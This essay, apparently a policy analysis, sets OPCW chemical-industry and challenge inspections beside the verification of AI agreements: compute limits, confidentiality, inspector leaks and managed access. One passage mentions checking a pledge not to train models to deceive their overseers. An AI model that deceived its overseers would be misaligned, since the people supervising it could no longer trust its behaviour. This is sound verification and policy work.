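If the plant began the year with 2 tonnes, made 12 and shipped 11, it should have 3 tonnes left. If its tanks hold only 2.7 tonnes, the company has to account for the other 300 kilograms, perhaps as waste, residue left in drums or material it blended back into a later batch. Inspectors usually pick some batch records and check that they add up to the yearly summary. Customers hold their own copies of invoices, so an owner who wanted to hide a diversion would have to falsify the sales as well as the production log, or disguise the loss as waste.

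Inspections of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs have narrower aims. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, inspectors check that activities match the declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. The Bureau tells American owners that spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports should be enough, but the British authority tells Schedule 3 owners to expect a full material balance. At an OCPF, inspectors need to confirm little more than that output is within the broad range declared.

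### What inspectors may ask for

The inspectors, not the company, choose what to inspect. They may interview any employee in the presence of a government representative and read any records they consider relevant to their mission. But they must keep to their mandate and may request only information they need for the inspection. If they can confirm the plant's output from production logs, they have no good reason to ask about the recipe, the profit margin or the company's research plans.

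The general rules also let the government's representative object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the team insists, the inspectors put the question in writing for the government to answer. They cannot force an answer, but they can record a refusal in the part of their report on the state's cooperation. This gives the government some reason not to object to everything.

Inspectors may not operate equipment, but they can ask staff to carry out particular operations. Government or company representatives take the photographs, and each side keeps a copy. At a Schedule 2 site, the inspection focuses on the declared plants. Access to the rest of the site depends on whether inspectors need something clarified and on the facility agreement. This is a standing agreement between the OPCW and the state on how to inspect that site, normally concluded within 90 days of the first inspection.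 If no agreement exists, managed access rules apply, which let the owner limit what inspectors see but still require the owner to show compliance.

These limits work at a chemical plant because an inspector can learn what matters from outside the reaction vessel. An AI inspector would similarly need to check how many chips a training run uses, and for how long, without learning how the model works. That would be harder, because a log detailed enough to prove what the chips were doing may also reveal a good deal about the model's size and design.

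Sampling is the most direct way to check for an undeclared chemical. The treaty's Schedule 2 rules state that sampling and analysis "shall be undertaken", but the UK National Authority describes sampling as an additional tool that the OPCW uses only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. It requires two more inspectors and about 20 square metres of laboratory space. Site staff take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the government may keep a duplicate. Inspectors analyse the sample on site where possible. If it has to go elsewhere, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories must test it. This guards against one laboratory's mistake, but more people handle the owner's material.

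### From preliminary findings to final report

Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors show the company and its escorts a draft of their preliminary findings. The company can point out errors and confidential details and suggest changes. The head of the team signs the finished document, and the government's representative countersigns to show that the government has taken note of it. In Britain, the escorts then check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking away any document without the company's consent.

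The inspectors have ten days to prepare a final report. It may contain only facts relevant to compliance and an account of how well the state cooperated. An inspector who disagrees with colleagues can attach a separate observation. The state can add written comments, which go to the Director-General with the report within 30 days of the inspection. American owners must tell their government within 90 days what the inspection cost them.

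"There is no pass or fail grade", the Bureau of Industry and Security assures companies. The UK National Authority describes three levels of problem that inspectors can record:

- **Gather further information.** The declaration has a minor error, such as an outdated owner's name or the wrong product code. The company usually corrects it in its next declaration.
- **Issue requiring further attention.** The company has left out a plant or a scheduled chemical, or its figures are considerably wrong. It and the government must take action, such as correcting the declaration and submitting it again.
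- **Uncertainty.** Missing records or refused access prevented the inspectors from ruling out diversion or Schedule 1 production. This casts doubt on the whole country's compliance.

If an uncertainty remains after the Director-General has asked the state for clarification, he must inform the Executive Council without delay. Otherwise the report stays confidential. A rival state's main evidence that an inspection went well is therefore that the Director-General has not reported a problem to the Council. That is enough if the rival trusts the inspectorate, but it would give an American or Chinese government little assurance in the first years of an AI agreement, before the inspectorate had earned a reputation.

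### What goes wrong in practice

Most problems involve paperwork. Minor errors are common, particularly at OCPFs and on first inspections. The UK National Authority says that more serious issues are relatively few and uncertainties are very rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that inspectors are particularly interested in who owns a plant and whether the company has used the right codes for its products. It recommends tax records, permits and licences as proof of ownership.

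Deciding where a site ends is harder. Several businesses may share one fenced chemical complex, and inspectors who expected to see all of it may find that the company has declared only part. The American rules define a plant site by operational control, which is not always the same as ownership. The Bureau associates this control with responsibility for budgets, production planning and decisions. It suggests giving the declared area a different name from the complex so that inspectors know before they arrive that only part of it is declared.

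This test would also suit rented data centres. The developer would have operational control of the run because it decides what to train, but the landlord would hold the electricity bills and the records of which machines the developer had used. An inspector would therefore need access to both companies, and a treaty would have to cover both.

Inspectors can record an uncertainty against a company that has done nothing wrong if its records are too poor to show what happened to its chemicals. The company must be able to account for them, and the inspectors don't have to prove diversion. An AI developer would face the same risk if its engineers had deleted logs from a failed experiment to save storage space. An AI agreement would therefore have to specify in advance which records developers must keep.

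### The inspection record

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The 200 inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector days, about half of them at OCPFs, and covered about 4% of all inspectable sites.

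Britain, for example, received five routine inspections in 2025, three of them at OCPFs, of which it had declared 66. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) states that one of the three OCPF inspections included sampling and that all five inspections ended without incident or unresolved issues. Britain has had 149 inspections of Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF sites since 1997, or about five a year.

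A year of clean inspections would be good evidence against widespread cheating but very weak evidence that no plant was cheating. Suppose that a fraction f of all OCPFs were secretly making weapons, that the OPCW picked the 137 OCPFs it visited in 2024 at random, and that inspectors always recognised a violation. The chance that every visit would come up clean is (1 − f)<sup>137</sup>, which falls to 5% when f is about 2.2%, or nearly 100 of the 4,441 inspectable OCPFs.

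Inspectors also have poor odds of catching a single cheating plant. An OCPF with an average 3% chance of a visit each year has about a 26% chance of at least one visit in ten years. The actual selection method improves these odds by favouring plants that could more easily make a weapon, but inspectors may miss things, especially in a 24-hour visit. This weakness would matter less in AI, because an inspectorate could visit every frontier developer several times a year.

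A more serious limit is that routine inspectors start from what a government has declared, and the case of Syria shows that they can verify every declared item without knowing what was left out. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW confirmed by January 2016 that all of its declared chemical weapons were gone. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it documented numerous chemical attacks after Syria joined, attributing some to Syrian forces. By March 2026, inspectors had settled only 7 of 26 outstanding issues with Syria's declarations, and more than 100 locations may have had a role in the weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). This was a military programme run by a government at war, so it is weak evidence about private chemical companies.

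Routine inspections have shown that inspectors can make thousands of visits to private industry, and that most declared sites are roughly what their governments say they are. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, the Convention's means of checking undeclared sites.

### Visiting and living on site

OPCW industry inspectors leave after each visit, but many proposals for AI would have observers stay. The draft treaty on superintelligence, for instance, calls for continuous supervision of AI chips, and an embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months.

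A 24-hour visit can reveal a lot about a chemical plant because much of the evidence stays in place. Making a nerve agent may require special alloys and ventilation that an engineer can recognise, and traces of a chemical can remain in pipes and waste. Inspectors can also weigh the current stock to check last year's records, since any missing material must have gone somewhere. Five days' notice gives a dishonest owner time to clean up, but usually not enough to refit the plant for a different purpose.

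A training run leaves much less behind. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 29 days. During the 120 hours' notice that an OCPF receives, the same chips could perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than the European Union's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. With ten times as many chips, the developer could start the 10<sup>26</sup> run after receiving notice and finish it before the inspectors arrived. The chips could then serve ordinary customers and would look no different.

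Many training runs last for months because developers make them larger, and engineers may change the mix of data, adjust settings or go back to an earlier checkpoint on any day. An inspector who came on day 40 would see the run only as it was that day. The developer could add a forbidden kind of training the following week, or carry it out later on the finished model.

A material balance for computation would help only in part. Inspectors could compare the hours that a data centre's chips were available with the hours its owner had recorded for training, serving customers and standing idle. At the thiodiglycol plant, inspectors can measure the closing stock themselves. Unused chip hours cannot be stored, so the only record of yesterday's idle chips is a log that the company wrote. Independent meters on the power supply or the chips would make the log harder to fake, if the inspectorate could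 protect the meters from tampering.

There is still a reasonable case for visits. A developer could save checkpoints regularly, and an inspector could pick two consecutive ones at random and ask the developer to repeat the training between them. If the declared code and data turned the first checkpoint into something very close to the second, the training log would probably be accurate for that stretch. A few short visits could then cover a run of several months. This check would not rule out another run on undeclared chips, and it would bring inspectors close to the code, data and weights, the assets the developer most wants to protect.

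Meters and occasional visits might therefore be enough to verify a limit on computation. But if a state has promised that its companies will stop a training run when a model shows a dangerous ability, the decision whether to stop may be made in an ordinary meeting, and an inspector who visits twice a year will almost certainly miss it.

### Earlier inspectors who stayed

Arms control offers two main precedents for inspectors who live on site. The first is the OPCW's own continuous monitoring of chemical weapons destruction while the large stockpiles lasted. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. In 2024, OPCW inspectors made only quarterly visits to a detonation chamber at the US Blue Grass plant, which was disposing of leftover waste. The OPCW kept inspectors on site while there was something dangerous to divert, then returned to periodic visits. An AI agreement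 could do the same by stationing observers at a data centre only during runs above a threshold.

A chemical weapons destruction plant can easily admit a resident inspector, because the state that owns the weapons wants the world to know they are gone. Even an inspector who understood every step of the process would learn little of value to a competitor.

The American inspectors at Votkinsk and the Soviet inspectors in Utah came closer to a working enterprise. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but the Votkinsk factory went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Inspectors had to watch the factory exit all the time because occasional visits could not have shown which missiles had left between visits. Each side had inspectors at the other's plant, which gave both a reason to treat the other's inspectors tolerably.

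Observers at an AI company would face the difficulties of both cases. The company would be a working business with valuable secrets, like a missile factory, but observers would have to watch the process from inside, as OPCW inspectors did at destruction plants.

Inspectors stationed in a country can also miss what happens at a particular site there. In August 2025, the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. It thought they might count as chemical weapons and advised the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. The OPCW has kept rotating teams in Damascus since that October, but they couldn't visit the base until the area was safe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The new government was cooperating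 and opened an investigation, so this may have been simple disorder. An AI observer based at a developer's headquarters could likewise miss a run in a distant data centre.

Keeping inspectors resident at AI developers would also take a lot of staff time by the OPCW's standards. A team of four, with each member working 220 days a year, would use 880 inspector days at a single developer, or about 40% of the OPCW's total for its 200 industry inspections in 2024. Covering five developers would take about twice that total. States could afford this if they thought the danger serious enough, since the OPCW's industry inspectorate is small. The greater burden would fall on the companies. The average OCPF inspection in 2024 took 8.3 inspector days, and most owners wait many years between visits. A developer with a resident team would host more than a hundred times as many inspector days in its first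 year as an OCPF does in one inspection. If chemical companies have found short, infrequent inspections tolerable, that is very little evidence about what a resident team would learn at an AI developer.

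## How confidential business information is defined and protected

How much a company loses through an inspection depends on what the inspectors learn and whether they keep it confidential. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex covers this problem, and the OPCW's member states have added a long policy on how staff must handle the information they collect. Negotiators and scholars considered the problem before the treaty was finished. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) compared the draft with earlier agreements, including nuclear safeguards and the 1987 missile treaty.

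### What counts as confidential

Confidential business information is commercial or technical information whose disclosure would harm its owner. At a chemical plant, it might include the composition of a catalyst, the temperature and pressure of a reaction, the yield (the share of raw material that ends up as product), or a list of customers. A competitor could use the yield to estimate the plant's costs, or the customer list to offer those customers a lower price.

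Trade secrets are the part of confidential business information that the law specifically protects. In most countries, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A customer list that a company left on an unprotected website might fail the last requirement and still be useful to a competitor.

Classified information is different again, because a government keeps it secret for national security. A formula for a protective coating on army uniforms could still be both classified and a trade secret.

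The OPCW's confidentiality rules can cover information that would embarrass a company without helping its competitors make a better product, such as a plant's record of chemical spills. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention.

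The OPCW's policy (2017) requires the Director-General to weigh how much a disclosure could hurt a state, company or person, and how much of an advantage it could give someone else. He must balance these against the needs of verification and the benefits of publishing general information. A company's record of a spill, for example, could count as harmful even though it gives nobody an advantage. A government can therefore have embarrassing information treated as confidential, but the policy forbids using the label to hide a violation. A company cannot apply the label itself and has to ask its government.

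The difference between secret and embarrassing information would cause more trouble at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. If an internal test found that a model could help someone break into a bank, the result would bring bad publicity, give competitors a clue about the model's capabilities, and possibly show that the developer had broken a commitment. Under the OPCW's definition, the government could label the result confidential but could not withhold it from inspectors on that basis.

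### What the OPCW collects and who sees it

The Annex limits inspectors to the information they need and forbids them to record anything irrelevant to compliance that they come across by chance. If they collect such information anyway, they must return it or destroy it under the state's supervision. The OPCW's policy applies this rule even to dust, since analysing it might reveal a catalyst, so inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their equipment or, as a last resort, leave the equipment behind.

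The policy has three levels of classification, based on how much harm a leak could do.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples from industry |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | Declarations that the state considers less sensitive |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, general cost information, inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Operating conditions, process diagrams, site plans, samples, customer lists with quantities sold |

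The state chooses the classification level for information it supplies, and the OPCW cannot lower it without the state's written consent. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024), then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, announced a new label, "OPCW Official", for unclassified material.

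Much of the most sensitive information never reaches OPCW headquarters in The Hague. In most inspections, the company can keep its process diagrams and customer lists at the plant and show them to inspectors only during the visit. Headquarters staff, however senior, can see the material that does arrive only if their work requires it. The OPCW must tell a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on its territory. It records who has seen each item and when, and nobody may copy a Highly Protected document without permission from a senior colleague. As far as possible, files identify plants by code rather than by name.

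Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. The Annex separately forbids staff from disclosing confidential information after they leave, with no end date.

The OPCW may have to make the facts in an inspection report less specific before sending them to anyone other than the inspected state. The state can argue that a detail is irrelevant, but it cannot keep the detail out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider it relevant after full consultation.

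Declarations are less private than inspection reports. The OPCW routinely gives each state's declarations to the other member states, even those classified as Highly Protected, because governments need them to judge whether others are complying. A company worried about a foreign government therefore has more to fear from what its own government declares than from what inspectors see and leave behind at the plant. The broad output ranges in an OCPF declaration probably protect the plant's owner better than any classification.

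Declaring computation in ranges would protect AI developers in the same way, but a rival government would then see little of the evidence and have to rely more on the inspectors' judgement.

### What a company can do after a leak

If an inspector tells a competitor about a British company's catalyst, the company cannot file a complaint with the OPCW, so it has to persuade the British government to make an allegation. The Director-General must then investigate. He must also investigate without an allegation if there is enough indication that someone has broken the rules. The OPCW's policy defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever its purpose or consequences, so the company does not have to prove that it lost money.

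If an inspector has a case to answer, the Director-General can suspend them while the investigation continues. The Director-General can also consult industry representatives whom the British government nominates. The full report goes only to those directly involved, but any member state can ask for a version without the confidential details. An inspector who still works for the OPCW faces disciplinary action. One who has left may receive a written censure, lose certain financial benefits or be barred from working for the OPCW again.

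Going to court is harder, because inspectors have legal immunity for their official work. The Director-General may waive it only if the breach was serious and caused damage, and an identified person was responsible. Even then, a national court needs jurisdiction, and under the policy each state decides whether its own law applies.

The company cannot recover its losses from the OPCW, because the Annex states that the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff. At best, the company could sue the inspector. Based on the salaries reported by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, an inspector earns at most about $130,000 a year and could not cover the loss of a manufacturing process worth tens of millions. Whether the company could claim compensation from its own government depends on national law.

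A Confidentiality Commission considers disputes over confidentiality breaches between a state and the OPCW, and between two states if both choose to use it. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The Commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, can make non-binding recommendations. It can impose a binding settlement only if the dispute is between two states and both have agreed to this. A company cannot bring a case.

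The Commission's members practise on invented disputes. The OPCW (2016) described one such exercise, and in 2024 Melono told the members that they would rehearse conciliation and arbitration with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration. This practice keeps the members familiar with the procedures, but it is not evidence that the Commission could settle a bitter dispute over a valuable secret.

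An AI developer would probably find these remedies inadequate. Disciplining an inspector would not restore a lost lead over a competitor, and the damage could far exceed anything the inspector could pay. States could instead set up a compensation fund, but they would have to agree on what a leaked research idea was worth and how a developer could prove that a competitor had not thought of it independently.

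### What is known about past breaches

The best-documented breach occurred in a war crime investigation and did not involve company secrets. In April 2018, the OPCW sent a team to investigate an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), an inspector who had helped the team began his own study of two cylinders found there. The team leader told him not to contact outsiders, but he recruited university professors, led them to believe that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected material. In May 2019, his assessment appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media.

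A second inspector, who left the OPCW in August 2018, continued to discuss Highly Protected information about the case with former colleagues, some of whom had no need to know it. The investigators interviewed 29 people over about seven months. Both inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators did not have enough evidence to show who had given the assessment to the website. The OPCW called the breaches deliberate and serious, and responded with more training and a review of its rules.

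Russian and Syrian supporters regarded the two as whistleblowers. The Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW (2020) sent the OPCW written questions about the investigation and asked it to publish them. Although the OPCW had hired outside investigators, it was judging people who had challenged its own findings, so its account of their conduct deserves some caution.

Even so, the rules did not stop Highly Protected files from leaving on a USB drive, and the OPCW opened its investigation only after the assessment was public. The motive appears to have been disagreement rather than money. An AI inspector who believed a developer was hiding something dangerous might feel a similar duty to speak out. An inspectorate would need a trusted way for staff to raise such concerns, or some would probably take them to the press.

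Leaks can also happen without help from staff. The OPCW (2023) reported that intruders had broken into a secure area of its premises, an incident it first described to member states in December 2021. It said member states' confidential information had remained protected, and it set aside €810,000 to start strengthening the building's weakest points.

None of this shows whether an inspector has ever leaked a company's secrets. The Director-General must tell member states about breaches every year, but the investigations are confidential. A company that lost a secret would have good reason to keep quiet, and it might never discover how its competitor had learned it.

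Even a public record with no reported leaks would not prove that none had occurred. Suppose that companies had detected no leaks in the 4,891 industry inspections up to August 2025. If they always noticed leaks, a rate above about 0.06% per inspection, equivalent to three leaks in total, would be unlikely. But if they noticed only one leak in ten, there could have been about 30.

### Whether the evidence can be separated from the secret

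Many of the OPCW's protections depend on whether information is relevant to verifying compliance, so they work best when a company can prove it is complying without revealing what makes it valuable.

The thiodiglycol plant in the earlier example might use a secret catalyst, which the figures in its material balance would not reveal. But the production figure comes from the company's own log, so a careful inspector might check it against raw material purchases.

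Suppose the plant used enough raw material to make 13.3 tonnes in a perfect reaction but recorded only 12 tonnes, a yield of 90%. If the catalyst gives a yield of 95%, the plant made almost 12.7 tonnes, and about 670 kilograms are missing. The inspector may therefore need to know the yield, which is also confidential. She can check it against batch records without taking them off the site or learning what the catalyst is made of.

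A limit on computation for AI would work in a similar way. The equivalent of the yield is utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that a training run achieves. A developer might want to keep this figure secret because it affects the cost of training. Suppose that an agreement sets a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer uses 100,000 chips that can each perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Even at full speed, the chips would need 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach the ceiling. If an inspector can confirm that the run took ten days, she doesn't need to know the utilisation. If it took 20 days, the developer would have to show that utilisation was below about 58%, but wouldn't have to reveal the exact figure.

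Suppose states promise to stop their companies from training models to deceive their overseers. Developers often train a model by giving it tasks and scoring its answers, so it learns to do whatever earns a high score. The tasks and scoring rules, known as the reward design, would be the obvious place to look for a violation. They are also valuable secrets, because they help determine what the model is good at.

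If a developer had 50,000 such tasks, ten of which reward deception, an inspector who read 500 at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. To have a 95% chance, she would need to read about 13,000, or just over a quarter of the collection, and by then she would know a great deal about how the company trains its models.

Other commitments would cause similar problems. If a developer had promised to keep instructions for making dangerous viruses out of its training data, an inspector would have to search the data to check. If it had promised not to release a model with certain abilities, the main evidence would be its internal test results, which a competitor could also use to judge how far ahead the developer was.

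In these cases, the OPCW's relevance rule would do little to protect the company, because the inspector would have a good reason to read the secret. The company would have to depend on the rules for storing and sharing information, and the Douma case shows that determined staff can get around those. Governments might therefore prefer commitments that are easier to check without exposing secrets, such as limits on computation, even if commitments about training would reduce the danger more.

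### What inspectors could take with them

A competitor needs a factory to use a leaked chemical process but only chips to run stolen model weights. The weights are also easy to carry. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

A developer can reduce that risk by keeping inspectors' devices away from the computers that hold the weights, but it can't stop inspectors from remembering what they learn. An inspector who finds out that a promising method failed after four months of work can pass this on in one sentence, even if the developer checks her bag and erases her laptop. She could also reveal something by accident. If she asked one developer why it did not clean its data in a particular way, its engineers might guess that another developer did.

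AI research ideas seem to lose their value faster than many chemical processes. At the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, an idea that halves the cost of training is worth about eight months of normal progress. A five-year secrecy agreement would probably outlast the value of most such ideas, if inspectors kept to it. But eight months may be very valuable to a developer trying to catch up.

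An inspector would be most tempted to break the agreement when changing jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that arms control recruits from fields with few private-sector alternatives, whereas AI companies would probably want to hire AI inspectors. They put an inspector's pay at $560,000 to $910,000 over seven years, an amount the best-paid engineers would earn in less than four months. They give no source for these figures, but the gap is large enough to matter even if the figures are only roughly right.

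The same researchers blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment for a loss of expertise. The limit has not been absolute, since the two inspectors in the Douma case first worked there for more than eight and more than thirteen years, and the OPCW later rehired both. A looser limit for AI inspectors would mean that fewer people leave with secrets, although those who left would know more.

A former inspector could help a new employer without openly breaking her secrecy agreement. If her colleagues proposed a method that she knew had failed elsewhere, she could argue for a different one. It would be almost impossible to prove that she was using confidential information. The OPCW's penalties for former staff would also do little to deter someone earning an AI engineer's salary.

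Developers already face the risk that employees will leave with confidential knowledge. If a company has 1,000 researchers and a tenth of them leave each year, 100 people take knowledge of its methods with them. A resident team of four inspectors who each served seven years would lose roughly one member every two years. Inspectors would therefore add few departures, but each could pose a greater risk than a researcher leaving. An inspector might see more of the company than most of its researchers do, might have worked at its competitors, and could come from a country whose government wants the company's secrets.

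A cooling-off period, during which former inspectors could not work for any AI developer, could reduce the risk. An inspectorate with 20 resident inspectors, four at each of five developers, would lose about three a year if they all served seven years. Paying each of them $500,000 to stay out of the industry for a year would cost about $1.4 million annually, which is very little compared with the value of the secrets. Enforcing the restriction would be harder. California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so the restriction might need support from federal law. American courts would have little power over an inspector who returned to China.

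An inspectorate could also split its teams, so that one inspector saw the records of chip use, another the reward design and a third the test results. Each inspector would work at only one developer. This would extend the OPCW's need-to-know rule and limit what any one person could reveal, but inspectors might miss violations that show up only when someone combines the evidence. For example, if the chip records showed 30 days of training and the tasks accounted for only 20, someone would have to compare the two totals to notice the gap.

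A third option is to let inspectors see results but not methods. The developer with 50,000 tasks could run a program on its own computers that searched all of them and showed the inspector only those that seemed to reward deception. Both governments would have to approve the program beforehand. If it worked well, it would check more tasks than the inspector could read, while revealing far fewer. To check a commitment about testing, inspectors could send their own questions to the model and see only its answers.

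The inspectors would still need to know that they were checking the right material. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, changes if anyone alters the file, so it could help show that the company later released the same model the inspectors had tested. But it could not prove that the developer had handed over every training task. A dishonest developer could leave out tasks that rewarded deception, and the inspectors would have to examine its training records to discover the omission.

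## Managed access and challenge inspections

Inspectors who suspect that a company has left something out need to see more than it has chosen to show them. The hardest case for the Convention's drafters was the challenge inspection, which can take inspectors to an undeclared military base or laboratory. The drafters wrote the managed access rules for these inspections because few governments would have agreed to them without some way to protect unrelated secrets.

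### From accusation to inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any State Party request a challenge inspection. The requesting state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. It must describe the suspected violation and supply the information behind its suspicion. It may withhold the exact location at first, so the accused state may learn where the inspectors are going only 12 hours before they land.

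The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state can vote. If both are members, 39 others can vote, and any nine of them can let the inspection proceed by voting no or abstaining. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the Council's other decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds in favour, whereas a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council blocks it. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would have no neutral members to screen out abusive requests.

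*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, sets the following deadlines for an undeclared site.

| Step | Deadline, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country |
|---|---|
| The accused state learns the location | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| It starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
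| It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours |
| It brings the inspectors to the perimeter | 36 hours |
| It gives them access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours |

The perimeter is the boundary of the area that inspectors may ask to enter. The accuser draws it on a site diagram, at least 10 metres outside any building or security fence. The accused state can propose a different boundary, but it must contain the whole requested area. If the inspectors and the accused state still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's boundary becomes final. The dispute delays the inspectors, but the accused state must still give them access inside the boundary that the accuser drew.

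While they wait, inspectors can log and photograph traffic at the exits and check departing vehicles. They can also sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people who leave, or their private cars.

An accused state that uses every delay can take 120 hours to open the site after learning its location. That is also the minimum notice for a routine OCPF inspection, but in a challenge inspection, inspectors watch the exits for the last 72 of those hours. A declared Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant must open within about 27 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, but OCPFs count as undeclared for this purpose, so the longer limit applies to them. Once inside, inspectors have 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to more.

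Watching the exits of a data centre would achieve little, because staff could send a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour and delete logs even faster. An AI agreement would therefore have to require companies to preserve records from the moment of notice, and preferably provide for copies that they could not alter.

### The accusing state's observer

No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the inspection team. The accusing state may instead send one representative, whom the Convention calls the "observer", to watch the inspection. This meaning is much narrower than "observer" in the sense of an outsider who might enter an AI company. The observer may come from the accusing state or a third country. The accused state should normally accept the observer but can refuse, in which case the inspectors record the refusal in their final report.

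If the accused state accepts an observer, the observer can travel to the perimeter, stay in contact with the accuser's embassy throughout and make recommendations, which the inspectors may ignore. The accused state decides how much of the site the observer can enter, but the inspectors must keep the observer informed about the inspection and their findings.

The observer rule is the closest the Convention comes to putting a rival's representative inside a private company. Suppose an AI treaty copied the rule and China accused an American developer of a forbidden training run. The American government could keep the Chinese observer out of the server room, but the inspectors would still have to report their findings to the observer. To protect a secret, the government would have to keep it from the inspectors too, or refuse the observer. (American law also lets the President refuse an entire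 challenge inspection on national security grounds.) An AI treaty could reduce the risk to secrets by limiting the observer's briefings to whether the findings support the accusation.

The observer is still worth tolerating because a government that has made an accusation may not believe a neutral inspector who reports finding no violation. It has less reason to doubt the finding if its own representative was there and saw whether the host was stalling.

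### What the host may hide and what it owes in return

The Convention gives a list of managed access techniques, which is not exhaustive. Each conceals something different.

| Technique | What it hides | What inspectors can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Recipes, contracts and research plans | What the rooms and equipment are for |
| Shrouding displays, stores or equipment | Readings, stock and machine designs | The object's size and position, and any part the host uncovers |
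| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Operating conditions and stored files | The physical layout of the process |
| Limiting sample analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products | Every other substance in the sample | Whether a listed chemical is, or was, present |
| Letting inspectors choose a set number or share of rooms | The contents of all the other rooms | Whether anything is wrong in rooms the host could not predict |
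| Admitting only individual inspectors to an area, in exceptional cases | The area, from the rest of the team | What one inspector can see and report |

Limiting the sample analysis is the most elegant of these measures. A full analysis might identify a secret catalyst, but an instrument can instead compare the sample with a library of listed chemicals and report only the matches. This shows inspectors whether the sample contains a listed chemical without revealing the company's recipe.

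Room selection protects secrets but makes violations harder to detect. If inspectors choose 10 of a building's 40 rooms at random, they have a 25% chance of opening the only room used for illegal work. If the illegal work takes up three rooms, their chance of finding at least one rises to about 59%.

If the host conceals an object or room, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it conceals has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must also allow as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches permit, and it may not use those rules to hide a violation. If the inspectors remain unconvinced after the host has made a reasonable effort, they cannot force entry. They can only describe in their report how much access they received and how far it let them do their job.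 Unlike the report on a routine inspection, this report goes to every State Party, although the sensitive details stay in an appendix at the OPCW.

British officials tried out these techniques at their own government's facilities. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from the trials. Walker concluded that the owner of even the most sensitive building can provide some form of access. He also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt the host was steering them. The trials mainly tested how to protect secrets, so they are weaker evidence that managed access would expose a determined cheat.

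Routine inspections depend less on managed-access techniques, because a facility agreement usually settles access at a Schedule 2 site. If a state later challenges a site that has such an agreement, the host must still give unimpeded access to everything the agreement opens to inspectors and can manage access only beyond that. An ordinary chemical company may therefore never need to shroud anything. Inspectors at AI companies would probably need similar techniques on every visit, because much more of what they had to examine would be secret.

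### Why no state has used the right

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. None had done so when Tucker wrote in 2002, and the Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging states to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none had been requested as of 2025.

One explanation is that the right may deter violations without being used, since a government has less reason to risk a secret weapons plant if inspectors can go anywhere at short notice. But Syria was not deterred, and states have often suspected each other of violations. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Tucker reports that some officials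 and analysts already feared the right would stop deterring violations if nobody used it.

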